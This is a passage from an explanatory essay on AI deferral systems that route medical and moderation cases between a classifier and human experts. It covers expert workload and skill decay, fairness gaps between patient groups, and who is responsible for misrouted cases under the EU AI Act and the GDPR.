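An audit should count how many days a week each moderator sees distressing material and record who leaves or asks for other work. A team average would miss a change in one specialist's exposure. If only one moderator understands a language, spreading the worst posts in that language more evenly requires hiring or training someone else.

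### Experts who are rarely needed

Routing can also leave an expert with too little work. Nguyen and colleagues mention experts whom a system ignores or leaves idle, but they do not measure what happens to those experts' skills. Suppose a better classifier classifies most growths itself and defers only four a day to Dr G. In a month of 20 working days, Dr G reads 80 growths, as many as Dr G used to read in a day. If one growth in eight is a G2, Dr G sees only ten G2s a month.

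Dr G's skill may decline with so little practice, and the clinic would take longer to notice. If accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, Dr G would make about 12 errors on 80 growths instead of four. The clinic now needs a month to collect those 80 cases, and some diagnoses will take longer still to confirm.

The audit should track how many cases of each diagnosis an expert reads in a month and the longest gap between them. An expert's share of the total workload can hide both, because an expert may be busy with G1 and almost never see G2. Taylor Phillips and colleagues found that mammogram readers recalled about 5% of women when they resumed after at least eight hours without reading, compared with 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. The study looked at gaps of hours, so it doesn't show how quickly a doctor loses skill over months. The clinic could have Dr G read 20 archived cases each of G1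 and G2 every month, which would provide practice and a regular measure of skill without risk to patients.

### When one person covers a whole domain

A clinic also takes a risk when it depends on one person for a domain. Two figures help measure that risk. The first is the share of the domain's deferred cases that goes to its busiest expert, which is 100% for both rashes and growths under perfect routing. The second is how much less accurate the best available substitute, which in the clinic is the classifier, is than that expert.

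| Absent doctor | Correct diagnoses a day when present | Correct diagnoses a day from the classifier | Extra errors a day | Extra errors weighted by gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr R | 304 of 320 | 192 of 320 | 112 | 112 |
| Dr G | 76 of 80 | 32 of 80 | 44 | 220 |

Dr G handles only a fifth of the deferred cases, but Dr G's absence does almost twice as much harm as Dr R's, measured by the severity of the errors. If Dr G takes 25 days off a year, the clinic will misdiagnose 1,100 more growths. Alves and colleagues warn that a jointly trained classifier could make this worse.

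The clinic should therefore first find a second reader for growths. Someone who is right on 80% of them would reduce the extra errors on a day without Dr G from 44 to 12. To stay in practice, that person would need some growths on ordinary days too. Sending them eight a day would add about one wrong diagnosis.

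## Checking whose cases receive the weaker decisions

A limit of 200 cases a day protects Dr R from overwork, but someone else must then decide the other 120 deferred rashes. How much the limit harms patients depends on how accurate those decisions are.

| Who decides the 120 surplus rashes | Accuracy on deferred rashes | Accuracy on deferred growths |
|---|---|---|
| Dr R, with no limit | 95% | 95% |
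| Dr G, after training to 80% accuracy on rashes | 89% | 95% |
| The classifier | 82% | 95% |
| Dr G, without training | 69% | 95% |

In the last row, where the shares are equal, patients with rashes are 26 percentage points behind patients with growths. The 74% average over all 400 deferred cases would not show which group is worse off.

Even a tired Dr R might serve these patients better than the alternatives. If Dr R's accuracy fell to 85% after the 200th rash, Dr R would still get 91% of all 320 right. The clinic may have good reasons to set the limit anyway, but it should know how much accuracy the limit loses. If the surplus goes to the classifier, accuracy on deferred rashes falls by about two points for every further 20 rashes taken off Dr R's list.

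### From classes to groups of people

When decisions are less accurate for one diagnosis than another, a group of patients with more of that diagnosis gets less accurate decisions overall. Suppose half of the 400 deferred patients are under 50. Of these 200 younger patients, 190 have rashes and 10 have growths, while 130 of the 200 older patients have rashes and 70 have growths. Perfect routing gives both age groups 95% accuracy. If the experts get equal shares of the cases, accuracy is 70% for the younger patients and 78% for the older ones. Sending the surplus rashes to the classifier instead raises accuracy to 83% and 86%. The gap appears even though the router doesn't use age.

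A gap can also arise within a single diagnosis, because an expert's competence may depend on the group. Suppose Dr R is right on 98% of rashes on lighter skin and 83% of those on darker skin, and one rash in five is on darker skin. Dr R's average is still 95%, so the accuracy table is unchanged. A second doctor who is right on 90% of rashes on any skin would look worse in that table and receive no rashes. Yet of the 64 rashes on darker skin deferred each day, this doctor would diagnose four or five more correctly than Dr R. Routing by a table split by group as well as by class would therefore improve accuracy both overall and for the worse-served group.

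### Deferral rates and accuracy after deferral

Groups can differ in how often the system defers their cases and, separately, in how accurately experts decide the deferred cases. For example, a group with a high deferral rate may wait longer for decisions but get very accurate ones.

Even when two groups have the same deferral rate, the classifier and the experts can be more accurate for one group than for the other. Equalizing the rates can also create or widen a gap in the groups' overall accuracy. Suppose the clinic sees 500 patients from each of two towns and defers 100 from the first and 300 from the second, whose rashes are harder for the classifier. Accuracy is 95% for both towns. The clinic then defers 200 from each town instead. Accuracy doesn't improve for the 100 extra patients deferred from the first town, because the classifier was already right on 95% of them. The classifier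 now has to decide 100 difficult rashes from the second town, and gets 60 right where Dr R would have got 95. Accuracy for the second town falls from 95% to 88%.

Equal accuracy doesn't require equal deferral rates either. In this example, the unequal rates were what kept the two towns' accuracy equal.

### When confidence misleads for one group

A router that defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident relies on a given level of confidence indicating the same chance of being correct for everyone. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. In each, the model could learn a shortcut that works for most cases but fails for some. For example, X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube, the usual treatment, so a model can learn to look for the tube.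 It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

The researchers raised the confidence threshold step by step and measured accuracy on the cases the model still answered. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on one dataset, rose and fell on three, and rose slowly on the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of that dataset's cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

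If a model has learned a shortcut, it makes many of its errors in the worst group confidently, and a threshold leaves those errors in because it removes only unconfident answers. Jones and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If the confidence of a group's correct and incorrect answers follows a symmetric, regular pattern, abstaining more often raises accuracy when the model is right on at least half of the group's cases and lowers it otherwise.

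They measured only the cases that the model kept, so their result doesn't show how the whole team performs. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 cases each, and the model is right on 90 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. It defers the 20 cases it is least certain about in each group. It would have been right on 12 of those in the first group and 10 in the second. An expert gets 19 of the 20 right in each group.

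| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all cases | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Classifier on the cases it keeps | 97.5% | 37.5% | 60 points |
| Classifier and expert together | 97% | 49% | 48 points |

The gap between the groups widens on the kept cases but narrows slightly for the team. If the expert were right on only half of the second group's deferred cases, the team's gap would be 57 points. A clinic therefore has to measure results across all of each group's cases, including the confident errors that no doctor sees.

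Jones and colleagues also tried training the model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstaining helped the worst group on every dataset. This method requires a group label for every training case. The models were image and text classifiers published between 2016 and 2019, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

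### Fair members can make an unfair team

A classifier and an expert can each be as accurate for one group as for another, yet be less accurate for one of the groups when they work as a team. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove this in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* with an example of four equally common kinds of case. In medical terms, all the patients are ill, and the system has to recognise the illness.

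| Kind of patient | Group | Classifier | Expert | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | A | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | B | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The classifier and the expert each recognise half of the patients in each group. The best team of the two recognises everyone in group A but only half of group B. Deferral helps where the two make different mistakes, and in group B they make the same ones.

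Nobody in group B is worse off than before. With these two members, the team can treat the groups equally only by giving up everything it gained for group A. A clinic in this position would do better to look for an expert who can recognise the fourth kind of patient.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies whether every group can gain from complementarity, where a person using an algorithm's advice does better overall than either would alone. It assumes that the team's loss on each kind of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. If the team did better than the person for every group, the algorithm would do at least as well as the team for every group, so the team could not beat the algorithm overall. A team that beats both the person and the algorithm overall therefore cannot improve on the person for every group.

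The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that at least one group does worse than it would if the person decided alone, but the proof shows only that some group does not gain. In a deferral system, that group can be the one whose cases all still go to the person.

Donahue and colleagues also show that complementarity can narrow or widen the gap between groups. In one of their examples, the person's losses on two kinds of case differ by 0.80 and the algorithm's by 0.60, while the team's differ by only 0.02. In another, the team has a lower average loss than either member, but its gap is about 0.84, slightly above the person's 0.80 and the algorithm's 0.83.

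The second example depends on the person sometimes following the worse advice. If a router always sent each group to the member who was better for it, the team's gap could not exceed the larger of the members' gaps. Suppose the algorithm decides the best-served group. The team's loss on the worst-served group is then no higher than the algorithm's, so the team's gap is no larger than the algorithm's. Charusaie and Samadi's example exceeds this limit because the better member varies within group A. A router that chooses well case by case can therefore widen a gap that routing whole groups would not.

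### Training a team for several groups

Keswani and colleagues addressed both problems, specialised experts and unequal treatment, in their 2021 work on deferring to several people. Their system trains a classifier and a deferrer together. For each case, the deferrer gives a weight between 0 and 1 to every expert and to the classifier, which it handles as one more member of the team. The weighted answers produce a single decision. Training minimises

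$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{classifier}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{team}},$$

where the two losses measure the errors of the classifier alone and of the combined answer. The constants can change during training. Starting *α*<sub>2</sub> at zero gives the classifier a head start, because the deferrer would otherwise learn to ignore its early, almost random answers. To avoid consulting everybody, a *sparse* version draws a small committee at random, favouring experts with high weights.

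They first tested it on 1,000 artificial points in three clusters. The classifier could learn one cluster. Two experts, much like Dr R and Dr G, were each always right on a different one of the other two clusters and guessed elsewhere. The classifier alone was right on about 67% of points, and the joint system was right on all of them. A method that ranked members by overall accuracy also reached only 67%, and one that modelled each member's errors separately reached about 83%.

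When the system could consult only one member per point, accuracy fell to 91%. Keswani and colleagues trace the drop to the classifier's own cluster, where the deferrer sometimes gave weight to an expert who could only guess. If the whole drop occurred in that cluster, which held a third of the points, accuracy there was about 73%.

### Two ways to count the groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Keswani and colleagues propose two alternatives. The *balanced* version minimises the sum of the groups' average losses, so each group counts equally. The *minimax-fair* version minimises the loss of the worst-served group. They prove that, with two groups, the best minimax-fair solution never has a larger gap in loss between the groups than the best ordinary one.

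These objectives can favour different systems. In the invented example below, one group has 320 patients and the other has 80.

| System | Errors in the large group | Errors in the small group | Total errors | Which objective prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 (5%) | 16 (20%) | 32 | Ordinary |
| Second | 24 (7.5%) | 12 (15%) | 36 | Balanced |
| Third | 40 (12.5%) | 10 (12.5%) | 50 | Minimax-fair |

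Moving from the second system to the third prevents two errors in the small group of patients and adds sixteen in the large one. The clinic has to decide whether that is worth doing, because it is a question of fairness that no training method can settle.

### Moderators and dialects

The main test was to detect offensive posts among about 25,000 from Twitter, 36% of which a separate model labelled as African-American English. Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 moderators, 15 less accurate on African-American English and five less accurate on other posts. The average moderator in the larger group would be right on about 80% of other posts and 70% of those in African-American English.

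They then collected real answers from 170 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who judged posts from a set of 1,471 balanced between the dialects. Each post received about ten answers. The table gives accuracy by dialect in both tests.

| Method | Simulated moderators: African-American English | Simulated moderators: other posts | Real people: African-American English | Real people: other posts |
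|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Joint system | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced version | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax-fair version | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated moderators, the minimax-fair version cut the gap from eight points to one and raised overall accuracy from 92% to 98%. Restricting the objective cannot improve the best achievable average, so the ordinary version had probably not found its own best solution. A method that sent every post to the same five moderators, those with the best overall records, also did well, at 95% and 97%, because some simulated moderators were good at both dialects.

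With real people, the fair versions made no significant difference. Deferral improved accuracy by three points on posts in African-American English and by 11 points on other posts. As a result, the classifier alone was four points more accurate on African-American English than on other posts, but the joint system was four points less accurate. The standard errors were two to five points, so these gaps are uncertain.

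It is also doubtful that the real people were specialists. Of the 170, 75 were more accurate on posts in African-American English, by 7.1 points on average, and 92 were more accurate on other posts, by 8.5 points. But each person judged fewer than a hundred posts. Someone who judges about 43 posts in each dialect, and is 77% accurate on both, will show a gap of about seven points on average by chance. A majority vote of everyone who had judged a post was right 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the joint system. Committees drawn using the deferrer's weights needed around 60 members to match the classifier.

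In the simulated test, Keswani and colleagues randomly ignored some moderators' answers during training so that the system would spread the work instead of relying on a few good moderators. Ignoring about a fifth did little harm, but ignoring many more lowered accuracy because the system could no longer identify the good moderators.

### Putting a price on the gap

Charusaie and Samadi instead set a limit on the gap and look for the most accurate system within it. The options for each case are the possible answers and deferral. Their rule chooses the option *i* with the largest

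$$\psi_0^{(i)}(x) - k\,\psi_1^{(i)}(x),$$

where *ψ*<sub>0</sub> is the option's chance of being right on case *x*, *ψ*<sub>1</sub> is its contribution to the gap between groups, and *k* is a price. This has the same form as the shadow price for a doctor's time. The system finds *k* from past cases by raising it until the gap is within the limit.

Suppose the limit applies to the share of ill patients the system recognises, and both groups have the same number of ill patients. At one value of *k*, a correct finding of illness counts for 20% more in the worse-served group and 20% less in the other. The classifier then reports illness when it puts the probability of illness above 45% in the worse-served group and above 56% in the other. The rule also favours deferral in the worse-served group, in proportion to the chance that the expert will correctly find the illness, so an expert's accuracy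 alone is not enough to apply it.

The choice of limit matters at least as much as the method. *Demographic parity*, one of the limits they consider, requires the system to give a positive answer equally often in both groups. In the clinic, growths make up 35% of the older patients' deferred cases and 5% of the younger patients', so requiring equal rates of growth diagnoses would force the doctors or the classifier to make errors. A limit on differences in accuracy, or in the share of growths recognised, suits a diagnostic clinic better.

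Charusaie and Samadi tested demographic parity on the task of predicting reoffending from the records of 7,214 American defendants. People had judged 1,000 of the cases. Their method produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier approaches, though it was not always more accurate when the size of the gap did not matter. In a second test, which predicted incomes from census survey data, they simulated an expert who was right for 85% of white people and 60% of others. The system stayed within its limits on new data, and its accuracy rose as they relaxed the limits. Both tests had a single expert, so neither involved choosing between specialists.

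Adjusting the routing rule does not give doctors more time to read cases. If the clinic sends its surplus rashes to the classifier, accuracy is 82% on rashes and 95% on growths. Because Dr R is fully occupied, the clinic could reduce the gap to a five-point limit only by making six or seven more mistakes a day on growths, which would help nobody.

### What to measure, by class and by group

The clinic should calculate the same figures for each diagnosis and for each patient group it is concerned about. As before, the classifier is right on 95% of the 300 rashes and 300 growths that are easy for it.

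| Measure | Equal shares: rashes | Equal shares: growths | Surplus to classifier: rashes | Surplus to classifier: growths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 52% | 21% | 32% | 21% |
| Accuracy after deferral | 69% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Deferred cases decided outside the expert's domain | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 81% | 95% | 88% | 95% |

Accuracy after deferral looks equal once the surplus goes to the classifier, because the 120 rashes that Dr R had no time for no longer count as deferred. The last row still shows a gap of seven points, so the clinic should include that row whenever it reports accuracy after deferral.

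The clinic should compare waiting times across patient groups separately from accuracy. In the earlier queue example, the average wait was 16 minutes for a rash and just under two minutes for a growth. At those averages, patients under 50 would wait about 15 minutes and older patients about 11, although decisions for both groups would be 95% accurate. The clinic should also record the longest waits, since an average can look acceptable while a few patients wait for hours.

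Comparing each group's results with its own results before the router was introduced shows whether that group is worse off, which comparing groups with one another does not. In Charusaie and Samadi's example, the gap between groups grows by 50 points, but no group does worse. In the two-town example, equalising the deferral rates makes one town worse off than it was.

Small groups take longer to check. With 200 deferred patients in each age group each day, a difference between 70% and 78% could easily be luck on a single day but is very unlikely to be luck over five days. Only ten of the younger patients' deferred cases each day are growths, so collecting 200 of those would take 20 working days. The clinic also needs to know which group each patient belongs to, even if the router never uses that information.

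The measures can point to the cause of a gap. If diagnoses for a group have low accuracy and many of its cases go to doctors outside their domains, the clinic is short of the right specialist's time. If patients with darker skin have the usual deferral rate and wait, and see the right specialist, but only 83% of their deferred rashes are diagnosed correctly, more capacity won't help. The clinic should instead look for a doctor who reads those rashes better than Dr R.

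## Assigning responsibility for deferred decisions

Comparing groups of patients helps the clinic find what to fix. A patient who was misdiagnosed will also want to know who was responsible. When a router has sent the case to the wrong doctor, the person who signed the diagnosis is rarely the only one responsible.

Suppose the manager wants the two doctors to have equal shares, so the router must give each exactly 200 cases a day. By two in the afternoon, Dr R's list is full. A patient arrives with a rash, R2. The classifier gives R2 a probability of 60%, R1 30% and each growth 5%. Dr R would have an 88% chance of being right, but the router sends the case to Dr G, whose chance is 32%. Dr G diagnoses a growth, G1, and takes a skin sample. Nine days later, the laboratory reports that the patient has R2.

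At least three parties could have given this patient a better chance, and so could Dr G if the system had let doctors hand cases back.

| Who | What they could have done | Chance of a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Dr G | Recognised a rash and returned the case to the classifier, if the system had allowed it | 67% |
| The router's designer | Treated 200 as a maximum, so that the classifier kept the case | 60% |
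| The manager | Raised Dr R's limit for the afternoon | 88%, or less if Dr R was tired |
| The clinic, which deployed the system | Trained Dr G to 80% accuracy on rashes | 82% |

The first figure is higher than the second because Dr G would have ruled out the growths.

These people knew different things. Dr G saw one patient, perhaps with no explanation of why the case had come. The designer knew how the quota worked but not how accurate the clinic's doctors were. A designer who copied Alves and colleagues' published formula would have built in exact shares. The manager knew the workload. Only the clinic had both the accuracy table, which shows that Dr G's accuracy on rashes is 25%, and the power to change the quota. Dr G is responsible for examining the patient properly, but the clinic and its manager bear most of the responsibility for the 32%.

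### Whose name is on the errors

Under equal shares, Dr R makes 10 mistakes a day on 200 rashes. Dr G makes 4 on 80 growths and 90 on the other 120 rashes. Dr G therefore signs 94 of the day's 104 wrong diagnoses among deferred patients, but would sign 4 under perfect routing. Dr G's skill is the same in both cases, and Dr G did not choose the quota.

Good routing also concentrates responsibility. With no limit on workload, Dr R makes 16 of the 20 daily errors on deferred cases. If one error in a thousand led to a formal complaint and the clinic opened 250 days a year, Dr R would face four complaints a year and Dr G one. The classifier makes another 30 errors a day on the 600 cases it does not defer. No doctor signs those decisions, so a clinic that investigates only errors in signed decisions would overlook more than half of the total.

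In American radiology, the last person to handle a case is already responsible for some earlier faults. Radiology Today discusses two cases in which poor X-rays failed to show an abnormality. Technologists may take the images, but the commentary assigns the "ultimate legal liability" to the radiologist who interprets them, because the radiologist must judge whether an image is good enough. In one case, the radiologist and the hospital shared a $1 million settlement. Holding the radiologist responsible makes sense for X-rays, since a radiologist can usually see that an image is overexposed and ask for another, but Dr G cannot tell from a patient's skin that the router had a better option.

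### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the situation in which people blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system, comparing it to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps.

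Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she objects that blaming them draws attention away from the designers who left out the indicator, the managers who had ignored clogged filters and cut corners on testing, and the regulators who tolerated it.

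Dr G is in a similar position to the Three Mile Island operators if the screen doesn't show that the case is probably a rash and came only because Dr R's list was full. But the operators were supervising an automatic process, whereas Dr G examines the patient and makes the diagnosis. Dr G has full control over the diagnosis but none over which cases arrive, so it would be unfair to blame Dr G for the 120 rashes and equally wrong to blame the router when Dr G misreads an ordinary growth.

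Elish bases her argument on a few well-known accidents and their press coverage. These cases show how an operator can end up being blamed, but not how often this happens.

### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Many governments try to make algorithms safe by requiring a person to oversee their decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the overseeing these policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and allow vendors and agencies to pass the blame for harm to low-level staff.

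His evidence mainly concerns people who check an algorithm's answer. Deferral avoids only part of that problem. A doctor who receives a case without a suggested diagnosis can't simply approve one, but clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more of the needed treatments after a message that the AI had deferred. The second flaw applies fully to the clinic, because its management could truthfully tell the public that a doctor decides every deferred case even while 120 rashes a day go to a doctor who guesses.

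Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the people involved can do what the plan expects of them. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Under this rule, the clinic would have to publish Dr G's 25% accuracy on rashes alongside its plan to send Dr G 120 of them a day, and reviewers would be very unlikely to approve that plan. Green writes about governments, so a private clinic would need some other reviewer, such as an independent ethics committee.

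### The case for a named decider

The opposing view is that routing makes responsibility clearer. In a pooled queue, any doctor may take any case, and until someone does, it may not be clear who has a duty to the patient. Radiology Today (2009) describes a dispute over X-rays left in a radiology reading room. The defence lawyer argued that leaving them there did not create a duty for the radiologist, but accepted that knowingly agreeing to interpret them would have created a doctor-patient relationship. This was one side's argument, not a court's ruling, but it illustrates the kind of gap in responsibility that assigning each case to a named doctor closes.

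A named doctor also has a reason to keep up their skill in the subject, and patients know whom to ask. Sharing cases among a pool of doctors can hide poor allocation. If the clinic's doctors took deferred cases at random, nobody would be responsible for the 140 correct diagnoses lost each day compared with perfect routing.

This view is right about competent deciders and compatible with Elish's objection to responsibility without control. Dr R, who has agreed to read rashes and can read them well, has both. If the clinic named Dr G for the same rash, an investigator would know whom to call but not why the diagnosis was likely to be wrong. The clinic therefore also needs to name someone responsible for the routing.

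### A radiologist who read 162 images in a day

Even a competent, named decider can receive too much work. In July 2000, Leonard Berlin, a radiology malpractice expert, described a lawsuit in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. According to Relias Media's *Guidelines offered to help radiologists avoid lawsuits*, a 54-year-old woman claimed a radiologist missed the cancer on her screening mammogram because he was overworked. She alleged that he had read 162 radiographs that day, compared with published averages of 50 to 70.

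The plaintiff alleged the figure of 162, which is between 2.3 and 3.2 times the average. A count also leaves out how difficult the images were and how long the radiologist spent on them. Part of Berlin's advice was for the organisation, that radiologists' mission statements should make clear that their income depends much more on good care than on productivity.

Doctors and courts have no agreed limit on radiologists' workloads. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly* reports that lawsuits over "reckless reading" are becoming more common. It also quotes Stephen Waite and colleagues, from a medical centre in New York, who found that no one yet knows how many examinations radiologists can read in a given time without losing accuracy. They warned that regulating workloads on so little evidence could do more harm than good.

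In many countries, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient could usually claim against the clinic too. It is harder to prove that the clinic itself was negligent in setting the workload, because no safe number of cases is known and European working-time law limits weekly hours, not the number of cases. But if the clinic's own audit showed that Dr R's accuracy drops after the 200th rash and the clinic kept sending more, it could hardly claim that it did not know the risk.

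### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The router's designer would normally be the provider, and the clinic would normally be the deployer.

In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs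 for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices that need outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
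| Systems already on the market before their date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Software that diagnoses skin disease would probably count as a medical device, so the clinic's date is likely to be August 2028. The router might fall under the earlier date, because Annex III also lists systems that allocate tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A router that picks doctors by their accuracy records arguably does this. If the clinic buys its system before the relevant date and nobody changes the design significantly, the duties may never apply to it, unless the system was intended for a public authority. It is unclear whether retraining the router for a new doctor would be a significant change.

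The Omnibus also allows the Commission to narrow some duties for products covered by other safety laws that protect people equally well. This power could affect Article 14 for medical devices but not Article 26, which is outside the range of articles the Commission may limit.

The word "competence" in Article 26 is the closest these articles come to regulating the choice between experts. If it means competence on the cases a person receives, the clinic is not allowed to give Dr G 120 rashes a day, but if it means general qualifications, the clinic can give them to any dermatologist. Organisations seem to prefer the second reading, which is easier to meet. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

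Dr G may not count as an overseer. The Act's drafters mainly had in mind people who monitor a system's output, whereas Dr G decides a case that the system has deferred. If only the person supervising the router counts as an overseer, the competence rule does not cover the doctors.

Articles 14 and 26 set no limit on the number of cases per person and no rule for when the right specialist is away. They do not require the deployer to choose the most accurate expert available, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so the clinic would not have to provide a second reader.

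The Act treats automation bias mainly as something providers must help overseers to notice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises this division of responsibility because the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The manager's quota is part of that context, and a warning from the software company about over-reliance would not change it.

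### When a human decision counts as one

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The most direct effect on the clinic concerns the 600 patients a day whom no doctor sees. A diagnosis that settles their treatment probably affects them significantly. Because the diagnosis uses health data, the clinic would need either their explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. If the clinic relies on consent, patients must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

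A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person is added at the end. The main ruling is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

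The CJEU held that, where the bank draws strongly on the score, producing the score is an automated decision. If it were not, the agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally could not explain it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the holding depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks used the scores. The judgment sets no percentage above which a person's decision stops counting.

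If Dr R and Dr G diagnose deferred patients without seeing the classifier's answer, the diagnosis is theirs. If they see its suggestion and adopt it almost every time, the suggestion might count as the decision. The clinic can check for this by recording how often the doctors depart from the suggestion, although frequent agreement could also mean that the doctors and the classifier are usually right.

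It is less clear whether choosing a doctor can itself be an automated decision. For the patient with the rash, the choice lowered the chance of a correct diagnosis from 88% to 32%, which is certainly significant, and the Court interprets "decision" broadly. But a low credit score almost always led to refusal, while Dr G remained free to reach any diagnosis. The ruling concerned credit and does not settle the question.

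The router also profiles the doctors under the GDPR, whose definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work. The router does this when it estimates each doctor's chance of being right. If the clinic paid per case, the router would determine most of their income. Dr G could then argue that the allocation is an automated decision about Dr G that carries a right to an explanation.

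### Records and powers that make responsibility traceable

The law therefore leaves most of the choice between experts to the clinic. To make that choice traceable, the clinic should record each routing decision when it happens. This is the entry for the misrouted rash:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 751, 14:00 |
| Classifier's probabilities | R1 30%, R2 60%, G1 5%, G2 5% |
| Estimated chance of being right | Dr R 88%, classifier 60%, Dr G 32% |
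| Decider chosen | Dr G, outside domain |
| Reason | Dr R at limit; Dr G below required share |
| Alternatives available | Classifier now, or Dr R tomorrow morning |
| Cases assigned so far today | Dr R 200 of 200; Dr G 100 of 200, including 40 rashes |
| Information shown to Dr G | None about the reason |
| Option to hand back | None in this version |
| Routing rule and owner | Equal shares, version 3; medical director |
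| Workload limits set by | Operations manager |
| Decision | G1, signed by Dr G at 14:06 |
| Confirmed diagnosis | R2, nine days later |

An investigator can see from this entry that the classifier was available and had almost twice Dr G's chance of being right, but the router sent the case to Dr G to fill a quota. Dr G had no warning and no way to refuse the case. If the screen had shown "probably a rash" and Dr G had ignored a button for handing the case back, Dr G would bear much more of the responsibility.

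The clinic must store the estimates as they stood at 14:00. If Dr G later trains on rashes, recalculating the entry from the new accuracy table would make the original choice look reasonable. Six months is also too short for errors that take a long time to discover, such as missed cancers, so the clinic should keep entries at least until it has confirmed the diagnosis and the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

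Records alone would not have helped the patient, so the doctors also need the right to hand a case back. Article 14's provision for overriding a system's output supports this right, if "send this to Dr G" counts as output. The right is useful only if someone else can take the case and doctors who use it don't lose pay or standing. A doctor who guesses on rashes will also fail to recognise many of them, as the discussion of referrals showed, so the screen should show when a case is outside the doctor's domain. Because doctors could use the option to avoid difficult cases, the clinic should count returned cases by diagnosis. Returned rashes would suggest a routing fault, while many returned growths would be a reason to talk to Dr G.

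The routing rule itself needs an owner with the authority to change the quota, send cases back to the classifier or stop the router. In this clinic, the owner is the medical director, who should approve every new version of the rule and receive a daily count of cases sent outside a doctor's domain. Under equal shares, the first day's count would have been 120 of 400. The medical director could have withdrawn the quota that evening, more than a week before the laboratory reported on the first patient.
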